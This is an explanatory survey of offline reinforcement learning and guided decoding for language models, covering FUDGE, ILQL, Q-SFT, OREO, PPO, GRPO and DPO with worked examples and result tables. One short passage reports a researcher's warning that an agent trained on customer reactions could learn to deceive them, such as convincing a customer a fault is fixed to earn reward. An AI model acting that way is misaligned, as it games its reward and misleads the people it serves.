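$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)+P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid \bar c)}$$

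The small model needs two runs to score every token in the vocabulary, while an ordinary classifier would need one run per candidate token. For a vocabulary of more than 20,000 tokens, this cuts the computation about 10,000-fold. When a small model with 345 million parameters steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, the time per generated token rose from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the large model's internal activations during generation, took 3.116 seconds per token.

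Krause and colleagues found that a model trained on labelled text could work better for guiding another model than for generating text itself. They trained one on positive and negative film reviews and used it to continue other kinds of text, but it tended to turn the prompts into film reviews. When they used it to guide GPT-2 XL instead, it changed the tone without changing the subject. A word such as "cinematic" is common in both kinds of review, so its probabilities under the two classes largely cancel in Bayes' rule and it has little effect on the result. Words that are more common in one class than the other still influence the result.

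### Setting the strength

A label gives the developer little control over how strongly the model favours the good outcome. Krause and colleagues get that control by raising the predicted success to a power $\omega$ greater than 1 before they multiply:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto \mu(a\mid s)\,P(c\mid s,a)^{\omega}$$

With $\omega=2$, the theatre's model would make the front-row offer 96% of the time, up from 75% with the "booked" label, and the three tokens in the table would get probabilities of 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50. The developer can change $\omega$ from one reply to the next without any training. Yang and Klein point out that FUDGE permits the same adjustment but leave it out because the result no longer follows Bayes' rule.

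Snell and colleagues apply the adjustment to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. They add a multiple of the advantage to each one, which gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto \mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\lambda\,A(s,a)\big)$$

Adding a number to a logit multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. FUDGE adds the logarithm of the predicted probability of success and Snell and colleagues add $\lambda A$, so the two methods differ only in how steeply the multiplier rises with the prediction. In the table, the advantages are −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6, and $\lambda=4$ changes the original probabilities to 0.13, 0.33 and 0.54. Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves the model unchanged, and increasing $\lambda$ brings it closer to always choosing C.

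This formula works with rewards of any size, while FUDGE's formula requires a probability. It also suits a predictor that has one output per vocabulary token and so scores every candidate token in a single run.

### One improvement over the behaviour policy

If the program adjusts only the token in the table and the model writes the rest unaided, the chance of success rises from 0.30 to 0.54 ($0.2\times0.1+0.5\times0.5+0.3\times0.9$). If the predictions are exact, adjusting every later token in the same way cannot undo this gain, because each adjustment moves probability towards tokens with a higher chance of success.

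The predictions don't change, though, and they still assume that the behaviour policy will finish the text. The method therefore improves on that policy only once, and the theatre's guided model still undervalues the question "How many do you need?".

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the further rounds of full reinforcement learning often make things worse. They worked with D4RL, a benchmark of stored data from simulated robots, and used three ways of turning the behaviour policy's Q-values into a better policy. One of them, which maximises the Q-value minus a KL penalty, beat the best iterative score in the benchmark's own paper on six of nine walking and running datasets that included data from trained agents. For a closer comparison, they ran the same code with one round, with a few complete rounds, and with many tiny ones:

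| Training data | One round | A few rounds | Many tiny rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium agent | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium agent | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium agent | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-cheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random actions | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Errors in evaluating the later policies can outweigh the benefit of more rounds. Random actions shift the balance towards more rounds, because the data cover many more situations and the behaviour policy's own values are a poor guide. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed data from the random and medium half-cheetah agents, surprisingly little medium data was enough to put the single round ahead. Text from human clerks is far from random, so this result favours the single round in the theatre too, to the extent that results from simulated robots apply to conversation.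 However, the researchers used the simulator to choose among six settings for each method, which a strictly offline developer could not do.

Goo and Niekum (2021) reached a similar result with a different algorithm in *You Only Evaluate Once*. They proposed the algorithm as a baseline that iterative methods ought to beat, but it was competitive on part of D4RL and sometimes better than any published method.

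In a 2026 test, *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* divides one change to a policy into several smaller ones, each measured from the policy before it. When the total change was small, one step averaged 66.6 on nine D4RL tasks and four steps averaged 69.1. When the total change was larger, one step fell to 41.9 while four steps reached 79.9. But both versions learned their values through repeated Bellman backups, so the experiment concerns the size of each policy change more than the choice to evaluate only once. For language models, it suggests that a developer should raise $\lambda$ with care.

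### When the scores are noisy

Snell and colleagues tested a single step of improvement on language, using 4 million Reddit comments to train models that replied to a post or comment. In the first task, an automatic filter scored each reply 0 if it was harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if highly toxic. In the second, a comment earned 10 if its vote total was positive and 0 otherwise. The models' new replies had no votes, so a separate model predicted whether each total would be positive. The one-step method used the same networks as the full method, ILQL, but it learned the average value of what commenters did next, whereas ILQL's estimate leans towards the value of the best choices.

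| Average score (higher is better) | Toxicity | Toxicity, noisy labels | Real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.51 | −3.48 | 4.87 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | −1.61 | 7.06 |
| One-step | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.23 |
| ILQL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.83 |

To make the labels noisy, Snell and colleagues randomly relabelled every moderately toxic comment in the training data as harmless or highly toxic. This more than doubled the toxicity of the text produced by filtered fine-tuning, but toxicity stayed at zero for the two value methods.

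For example, suppose half of all comments are mild and always score 0, and the other half are borderline and score 0 or −10 with equal chance. A filter that keeps only the zeros keeps every mild comment and half of the borderline ones. A third of its training set is therefore borderline, and the model learns to write borderline comments a third of the time. Borderline comments score −5 on average, but the model can't learn this from the filtered data because the −10 scores have been removed. A predictor trained on all the comments learns this average. With $\lambda=1$, the guided model multiplies the odds of a borderline comment by $e^{-5}$ and writes borderline comments less than 1% of the time.

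The gain comes from having a reliable average and being able to act on it strongly. With no extra strength, FUDGE's formula would multiply the probability of borderline comments by their 50% chance of a zero, and a third of the output would again be borderline.

That freedom also explains the perfect zeros. Snell and colleagues reported the best result over several values of $\lambda$, and the one-step method reached zero only when $\lambda$ was 16 or higher. At 16, its replies were about as varied as an even choice among 80 possibilities, and their measured similarity to human replies had fallen to 0.14, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning. At 32, both variety and similarity were practically zero, probably because the model often wrote nothing.

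The result at $\lambda=4$ is more useful. The one-step method scored −0.34 there with the original labels and −0.41 with the noisy ones, still much better than filtering. Its replies were also more varied than the filtered model's and just as similar to human ones. The case for averaging noisy scores therefore doesn't depend on the degenerate settings.

Real votes were harder to optimize for. The one-step method did best at $\lambda=1$, where it scored 6.23, less than filtered fine-tuning. It scored 4.66 at $\lambda=2$, slightly worse than no guidance, and 0.09 at $\lambda=8$. Exact predictions could not have caused this drop, so either the predictor was wrong about the replies it favoured, or the scoring model's ratings did not match real votes. ILQL scored 6.29 at $\lambda=1$, almost the same as the one-step method, and reached 9.83 only at $\lambda=32$, where it gave nearly the same reply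 every time. Most of the gap between the two methods' best scores, 6.23 and 9.83, therefore reflects how well each withstood strong guidance. When Snell and colleagues replaced the real votes in the training data with the scoring model's labels, both methods scored 10.0.

### Guided decoding since 2025

Recent work applies the same design to larger models and newer sources of feedback. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) steers a frozen language model with a small guide that learns from comparisons between answers. The current guided model writes the beginning of an answer and the original model finishes it. The guide then learns to predict whether the result will be preferred to the original model's default continuation, which takes the most probable token each time. On mathematics and sentiment tasks, PITA performed about as well as Q#, a guided decoder with access to the true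 reward, and better than a version of Q# that first had to learn a reward from the comparisons. PITA keeps collecting new answers during training, so it isn't strictly offline.

Bobbili and colleagues also rely on a theoretical result from the work on Q# that strengthens the case for a single round of improvement. When a model writes one reply and the reward comes at the end, a predictor that learns the tilted average of the original model's rewards, rather than the plain average, gives the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, so further rounds cannot improve it.

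The result doesn't carry over to conversation, because the customer's replies are random and the model cannot choose them. Some of the theatre chats that opened with "How many do you need?" ended in a booking, so a tilted average over all complete chats with that opening approaches 1 as $\beta$ shrinks, even though no policy could book more than 72% of those customers. A correct calculation would apply the tilt only to the model's words, which requires working backward through the chat turn by turn.

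All of these methods need a predictor that can judge unfinished text, and the reward models that developers usually have cannot do this well. A reward model scores complete answers, and its training normally uses only the output at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested whether seven such models could pick the better of two answers from the first half of each. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nikulkov then added a penalty for the difference between the score at each token and the final score, and a smaller refinement that keeps neighbouring scores close. This is essentially Yang and Klein's training on every fragment. Accuracy on half-finished answers rose to between 58% and 89%, and accuracy on complete ones barely changed.

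More accurate prediction takes more computation for every token the system generates. A labelled model needs no such extra computation after training. Snell and colleagues' method runs two transformers of the same size during generation, one to write and one to estimate values. A smaller predictor takes less computation but tends to be less accurate. In Nikulkov's tests, a predictor with 0.6 billion parameters picked the better half-finished answer 63.5% of the time, and one with 32 billion did so 88.9% of the time.

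## The case for full offline reinforcement learning

Supporters of full reinforcement learning want to estimate how well a conversation could go if the model acted well from this point on. Even a better predictor of stored outcomes doesn't estimate this, because it still predicts what the people in the data would have done next. Supporters argue that a fixed dataset often holds enough information to make the estimate, even when nobody in it acted well from start to finish.

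Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, gives the example of a technical-support desk with two kinds of expert, one good with people and the other good at fixing faults. The friendly expert asks an angry customer about their day, which improves the customer's mood, but then gives a wrong answer. In another conversation, a customer in a good mood stays patient through a long repair. An angry customer with a complicated fault needs both the calming and the repair, but no stored conversation contains both.

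Filtered fine-tuning drops the friendly expert's conversation because it failed. Conditional imitation labels the whole conversation a failure, including the small talk. A dataset-value method gives the small talk little credit because such experts went on to achieve little. Full reinforcement learning can treat the customer's improved mood as a new starting point. In other conversations, patient customers often end up with working computers, and a Bellman backup passes that value back to the small talk.

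The network has to recognise that two calm customers in different transcripts are in a similar position. Levine, who co-wrote the ILQL paper, expects pretraining to teach it to do this, since a customer's mood helps predict what they will type. He leaves open how much data pretraining saves. His group had worked with tens of thousands of interactions, but some tasks offer only a handful of complete dialogues. He also warns that an agent trained on people's reactions could learn to persuade or deceive them. A support agent might earn its reward by convincing customers that it has fixed the problem.

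### Why the best-looking token is often a mistake

The best-action Bellman equation uses the highest value among the next tokens that the data support. Almost every long text occurs only once in language data, so the program has one observed next token and no list of the other supported ones. The simplest substitute, taking the maximum over the whole vocabulary, is unreliable because the network's values for untried tokens are guesses, and the maximum picks out the guess with the largest upward error.

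Suppose each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a true value of 0.30, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will be about 0.72. A backup carries that overestimate into the value of the previous step, where taking the maximum again can add more error. Online training would soon sample the overrated token, get a poor result and lower the estimate, but offline training can't make this correction because it collects no new results.

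ILQL builds on implicit Q-learning, a method by Kostrikov and colleagues that learns values without computing this maximum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the approach in-sample learning because the value updates use only actions that occur in the data.

### How ILQL approximates a maximum

ILQL's value network reads the text so far and produces a Q-value for every possible next token, along with a single value $V$ for the text itself. Training minimises two losses over the stored tokens:

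$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=\hat Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The Q loss is an ordinary Bellman backup. The V loss is an expectile loss, which weights the squared error by $\tau$ when a stored action's Q-value is above $V$ and by $1-\tau$ when it is below. With $\tau=0.5$, the weights are equal and $V$ settles at the average Q-value. A higher $\tau$ pulls $V$ towards the Q-values of the best actions in the data.

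For example, suppose four equally common actions have Q-values of 0, 0, 0 and 10. The loss is smallest where the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$\tau(10-V)=3(1-\tau)V$$

A weight of 0.5 gives $V=2.5$, the plain average, and a weight of 0.9 gives $V=7.5$. The same calculation for the theatre shows how the choice of weight can change the model's behaviour:

| Weight $\tau$ | Values 0, 0, 0, 10 | Theatre, after "two" | Theatre, opening with "How" |
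|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Opening with "Sunday" has a value of 0.50 at every weight. The question "How many do you need?" has a higher value only when $\tau$ is above about 0.85, so a developer who uses 0.8 gets the same opening as with a dataset-value method. A very high weight is risky because $V$ then depends on the few highest Q-values, which are the most likely to be overestimates. Snell and colleagues trained with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on most tasks and reported the best result. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) notes that the best weight depends on the task and the dataset, which makes it hard to choose without testing the policies.

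ILQL needs separate Q and V estimates because the customer's behaviour is partly luck. The squared error in the Q loss averages over everything the customer might do, and only the V loss gives more weight to the agent's better choices. Half of the "Sunday" chats ended in a booking, but an expectile taken directly over their returns would be 0.90 at $\tau=0.9$, because it would treat the customer's decision as something the theatre could control.

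### Keeping untried tokens down

During generation, ILQL adds $\lambda$ times the advantage to the logits of a language model fine-tuned on the stored text, as the one-step method does. Tokens not tried in the data can again cause problems, because the fine-tuned model gives many of them a small probability and the network's Q-values for them may be far too high. A large $\lambda$ would then give an overestimated token a high probability.

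Snell and colleagues therefore add a third term to the training loss:

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}\right]$$

This term is the usual next-token loss with Q-values in place of logits. It raises the stored token's value relative to every other token in the vocabulary, which lowers the values of untried tokens. It comes from conservative Q-learning, and with a finite vocabulary it takes no more computation than an ordinary supervised loss. The weight $\alpha$ has to stay modest, because this term on its own would make the Q-values reproduce how often people chose each token, regardless of the reward. The weight was set by hand to 1.0 for dialogue about images, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for the word game Wordle.

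The original implicit Q-learning method trains a separate policy, weighting each stored action by the exponential of its advantage. Snell and colleagues found this somewhat unstable for language models, probably because a few examples with very large weights dominate the updates. Applying the advantages during generation avoids this weighted training.

ILQL needs two transformers during generation and three during training: the fine-tuned language model, the value network and a slowly updated copy of the value network. The copy supplies the $\hat Q$ in the V loss so that the value network isn't trained toward its own latest estimates. The value network also has two Q outputs, and ILQL uses the lower one to guard against overestimation. Training took about twice as long as supervised fine-tuning. With GPT-2 small, no run took more than three days on one GPU.

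The extra rounds of improvement take no more work than the one-step method, because Snell and colleagues obtained the one-step method by running the same program with $\tau=0.5$.

### Earlier methods: ψ-learning and CHAI

Jaques and colleagues had already applied offline reinforcement learning to dialogue in *Human-Centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their ψ-learning works on single tokens and moves each Q-value towards

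$$\frac{r}{c}+\log\mu(a\mid s)+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')$$

where $c$ scales the reward. The sum acts as a soft maximum over the whole vocabulary, untried tokens included. The program also has to query a language model for $\mu(a\mid s)$ at every training step, so errors in that model enter the values. Snell and colleagues adapted ψ-learning to GPT-2 and often got incomprehensible text, though they allow that more careful tuning might have helped.

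CHAI, which Verma and colleagues introduced for online bargaining in *CHAI* (2022), scores whole utterances, so its conservative term needs alternative utterances whose scores it can lower. For their comparison, Snell and colleagues sampled five alternatives for each stored utterance in advance, which took more than 30 hours for one dataset. To generate a reply, CHAI samples several complete candidates and chooses the one with the highest Q-value. This took 12.1 seconds per dialogue, while ILQL, which adjusts each token as it writes, took 5.1. CHAI's best score on that task equalled ILQL's, so the case for working with tokens rests here on computing time and ease of tuning.

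### Storing values as token probabilities

ILQL computes its values with new layers that start with random weights. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, argue that this wastes part of what the model learned in pretraining, because the new layers use the model's internal features but ignore its next-token probabilities. They also suspect that the squared-error loss works badly in large networks, because its targets keep changing as the network learns. Q-SFT instead stores the values in the next-token probabilities.

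To see how this works, suppose the vocabulary contains a dummy token that never appears in the data. For each stored token $a$, the loss gives weight $w$ to that token and the remaining $1-w$ to the dummy:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\log p(a\mid s)+(1-w(s,a))\log p(\text{dummy}\mid s)\big]$$

The loss is smallest when $p(a\mid s)=\mu(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)$. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the model copies the data. If the weight is the action's value, each learned probability equals how often people chose the action multiplied by how well it works out. Dividing by $\mu$ recovers the value, which the program uses to compute the weight for the previous step:

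$$w(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p(a'\mid s')}{\mu(a'\mid s')}$$

Q-SFT spreads the remaining weight evenly over the rest of the vocabulary instead of using an actual dummy token. In the theatre example, after the customer answers "two", the front-row offer gets a probability of $0.25\times0.9=0.225$ and the apology gets $0.75\times0.1=0.075$. The other 0.70 is split among the remaining tokens, which get about 0.00001 each. Dividing the first two probabilities by the clerks' frequencies gives 0.9 and 0.1 again, and the maximum, 0.9, passes back to the opening question.

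Hong and colleagues prove that the learned probability lies between two limits:

$$\mu(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)\;\le\;p(a\mid s)\;\le\;Q^*(s,a)$$

The result assumes that the total reward never exceeds 1, which rescaling the rewards can ensure. It also requires an action's value to be at least $1/(|\mathcal A|-1)$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the vocabulary size. For GPT-2 this threshold is about 0.00002, so it excludes only actions that a good policy would avoid. The upper limit keeps the estimated value of any action the result covers from exceeding its true value.

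The lower limit causes a problem when a good action is rare in the data. At generation, Q-SFT multiplies the behaviour policy's probability by $\exp(\lambda p)$, where $p$ is the learned probability, not divided by $\mu$. If only one clerk in twenty had offered the front row, the learned probability would be about 0.045 for the offer and 0.095 for the apology. The multiplier would then be larger for the apology, even though its true value is one-ninth of the offer's. Dividing by $\mu$ first would correct the order, but it would also magnify small errors when $\mu$ is very small.

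Language models already output token probabilities, so Q-SFT needs no new output head and can start from the pretrained weights. Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, for most language tasks, and LLaVA-1.6 for household tasks with images. For a guessing game, they also trained GPT-2 models up to five times larger on a tenth of the data, and Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with model size. Generation still requires two models, one for the behaviour policy and one for the values.

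### One model for both the values and the text

Several methods since late 2024 need only one model for generation. They start from the reward minus the penalty for drift, which replaces the hard maximum in the Bellman equation with a soft one:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

This is the tilted average of rewards under the reference model, computed one token at a time. It offers some protection against untried tokens, because each one is weighted by its reference probability. A token with a probability of one in a million affects the result only if its estimated value is about $14\beta$ higher than the others, so the protection weakens as $\beta$ shrinks.

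The best policy's log-probability ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, equals $(Q-V)/\beta$, so the policy contains the advantages and nothing needs to add them during generation. When the text grows by exactly the token the model chose, the best policy and its value function satisfy

$$V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})=r_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

at every step. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, train a language model and a separate value network together to reduce violations of this equation. If one token lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.2, the equation with $\beta=0.2$ cuts that token's probability to about 14% of what it was. Tokens that leave the value unchanged keep their probability, even in an answer that turned out wrong.

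Wang and colleagues contrast their method, OREO, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of better and worse answers for training, while OREO can use any mixture of right and wrong answers. DPO also applies the equation only to the sum over a whole answer, so it cannot identify which step went wrong. OREO brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 52.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and beat filtered fine-tuning and DPO. The value network is optional after training, but it can still be used to choose among possible next steps.

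In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) use the model's own logits as Q-values, so training doesn't need a separate value network either. They found that a plain Q-learning loss is poorly suited to a pretrained model. It would start changing the model even if every reward were zero, because the model's logits weren't trained to satisfy a Bellman equation. ShiQ therefore learns only the difference from the original logits, which starts at zero. A plain loss would also carry a final reward back only one token per update, so the reward would take about 500 updates to reach the first token of a 500-token answer. ShiQ speeds this up by using equations that span many tokens.

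Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, go further and add up the errors over the complete answer before squaring. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\left(V(s_1)-\frac{r}{\beta}+\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

where $V(s_1)$, here in units of $\beta$, comes straight from the logits at the end of the prompt. The expression is zero when the log-probability ratio of the answer equals $r/\beta-V(s_1)$. That is the exact solution for a reward with a drift penalty, with $V(s_1)$ in place of $\log Z(x)$. The network thus learns the sum over all possible replies that nobody can compute directly.

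Yuan and colleagues prove that training with this loss on stored data from any source leads to a near-optimal policy, though it needs more data when the stored answers differ greatly from what the trained model would write. Their experiments, however, sampled new answers from the current model at each step, so the results support the loss function more than offline training. With four answers per problem, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 30.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 28.9% for GRPO. With one answer per problem, their method scored 24.1% and PPO 25.4%, but their method did better than PPO on three of the other five tests and used a third less memory.

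Later work has mostly kept the new samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) estimates the optimal value of a prompt as the tilted average over a group of sampled answers, then trains on answers from a copy of the model that is some updates behind. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) extends the method of Yuan and colleagues to a game where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. When an attempt misses, the program changes the target in the prompt to the number the model reached, which turns the failure into a correct example. This raised single-attempt accuracy from 56% to 64%.

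The cancellation assumes that nothing random happens between the model's tokens, so it fails once a customer replies. Two chats can contain the same words from the theatre but end differently because of the customer, and no single probability satisfies the equation for both. The proof by Yuan and colleagues therefore doesn't cover the interactive tasks for which Levine proposed offline reinforcement learning.

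### Expectile learning in larger agents

ILQL's approach is still used for tasks with many steps. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as one of two popular offline options, along with predicting the final return. *Best-of-Q* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning to rank the possible actions of an agent that works from images and text, partly because the method's expectile learning can combine pieces of different trajectories.

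*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied expectile learning to Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, models roughly 60 times larger than GPT-2 small. Unlike ILQL, it estimated values for whole actions, such as "take the vase", and used advantages to weight the examples in a final round of policy training, so the trained agent needs no value network when it acts. The training data combined expert demonstrations with attempts by a model that had learned to imitate the experts.

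With Mistral-7B, the agent completed 97.0% of unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, compared with 74.8% for GLIDER, an earlier offline method that also splits tasks into subtasks. But Zhen and colleagues also replaced the growing transcript with a short running summary of progress, and report that imitation alone beat the existing methods when it used these summaries. Much of the lead over GLIDER may therefore come from the summaries. The experiment still shows that expectile learning can run on models of this size.

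### Credit for individual tokens

Value functions can also help show which tokens in an answer mattered. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. According to *OPPO* (2026), the ideal credit for a token is the change in expected reward from just before it to just after it. A wrong formula would then get negative credit, and a later correction in the same answer would get positive credit. This only works if the value estimates are accurate enough for their differences to reflect real changes in expected reward.

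*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) improves the value estimates by giving the value model up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong, along with the unfinished answer. These attempts show what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to go wrong. The extra input is harmless because the value model is used only during training. However, the input must not include the rest of the answer being evaluated, because a value model that received that answer and its reward simply repeated the reward and learned nothing about individual tokens.

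They trained the value model offline on stored answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the middle of an answer, where prediction is hardest, its average squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.29 for a value model without the other attempts. They then fixed the value model and trained the policy on 1,024 sampled answers:

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5% | 72.4% |
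| Filtered fine-tuning, with all the offline data | 13.0% | 72.5% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, token credit from an ordinary value model | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, token credit from the value model with other attempts | 29.3% | 84.7% |

The two PPO rows both use token-level credit and differ only in the accuracy of their value estimates. Token-level credit did worse than GRPO's uniform credit when the estimates were poor and much better when they were good. This may help explain why, as Manvi and colleagues acknowledge, earlier value-based methods for language often did worse than even supervised baselines. Their results cover a single small model on mathematics, with one short round of policy training.

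The value model in this experiment predicts how the current policy would finish an answer, so it estimates $V^{\pi}$ rather than the optimal values that ILQL and Q-SFT aim for. The experiment shows that stored data can teach a language model to judge individual tokens accurately, but the policy improved by training on its own sampled answers.

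## The case for training on the model's own new outputs

Some researchers think that new samples, like those that improved Manvi and colleagues' policy, matter more than the choice between imitation and value learning. They expect either approach to do reasonably well if the model keeps training on its own new samples, and to fall short otherwise.

They argue first that a stored dataset leaves out mistakes the trained model may make. The theatre's clerks knew the seating plan, so no stored chat shows a clerk promising a seat in a row that doesn't exist. A trained model may well make that promise, and it then has to continue from a text unlike anything in its training data. Small error rates also add up. If a model has an independent 1% chance of straying from familiar text at each token, it has an 87% chance of straying at least once in a 200-token reply.

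Training for reward makes the problem worse because, by design, it moves the policy away from the behaviour policy. It also tends to favour phrases that the network scores too highly, and new samples would expose these errors.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that the point about mistakes applies to text. Practice helps a robot steer back onto the road, but a language model usually can't delete what it has written. Models that reason at length before answering weaken this objection. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model R1-Zero began to write "wait" and rework its earlier steps during training, without being shown how. A model can recover from a mistake by writing more, at least when its final answer comes at the end.

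### How PPO and GRPO learn from new samples

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO for robots and games. Applied to language, it repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes a batch of replies, and the program records the probability that the model gave each token.
2. The program scores the replies, and a value network helps it estimate each token's advantage.
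3. The program updates the model several times on this batch, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowering it for those with negative ones.
4. The program discards the batch and starts again with the updated model.

By the second update in step 3, the batch is already slightly out of date. PPO therefore limits how much the model can gain from changing any one token. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its recorded one. PPO maximises the average of

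$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within the given range. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the model gains by raising that probability to 0.36 and gains nothing beyond it. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive stops at 0.24. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If the good token's probability falls to 0.20, the unclipped term applies and training can still push it back up.

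GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually draws many more samples per prompt than PPO because it compares each answer only with the others in its group.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43=1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43=-0.58$. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If the update raises the probability of a token in the right answer from 0.30 to 0.33, that token's term in the objective rises from 1.73 to 1.90. The term stops growing at 2.08, when the probability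 reaches 0.36.

The program then draws four new answers. If two are now right, the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so a success counts for less once it becomes common. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek used groups of 16, with 32 problems per training step, and subtracted a small KL penalty. Later users have changed the method. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

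### DPO, the usual offline comparison

DPO learns from stored pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to avoid the cost of sampling during training and the separate reward model that PPO needs for human preferences. They started from the exact solution for a reward with a drift penalty and solved it for the reward:

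$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They also assumed that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, through the logistic function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both answers have the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes $Z(x)$, the sum that nobody can compute. What remains is an ordinary classification loss. Let $h(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other. The loss is then

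$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{h(y_w)}{h(y_l)}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters.

However, the loss depends only on the ratio between the changes in the two answers' probabilities. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the ratio is 4. The ratio is also 4, and the loss is the same, if the preferred answer falls to half its original probability and the other falls to an eighth. In the second case, probability has moved away from both stored answers and towards other text that nobody has scored.

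### What happens when the samples are newer

DPO can also be run online. A developer can have the current model write new pairs and apply the same loss to them, so the age of the samples can change while the rest of the method stays the same. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did this with the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the model wrote the training answers, and they replaced that copy with the latest version after every $s$ updates. Offline training never replaced it, online training replaced it after every update, and semi-online training used $s$ values of 5, 10 or 100.

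They trained separate models on maths problems and on ordinary chatbot requests, which have no single right answer. For maths, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer, and each DPO pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one. For chatbot requests, a reward model scored the replies, and each pair contained the best and the worst. The first two columns below give accuracy on maths tests, and the last two give scores on tests of general helpfulness, judged by GPT-4o.

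| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
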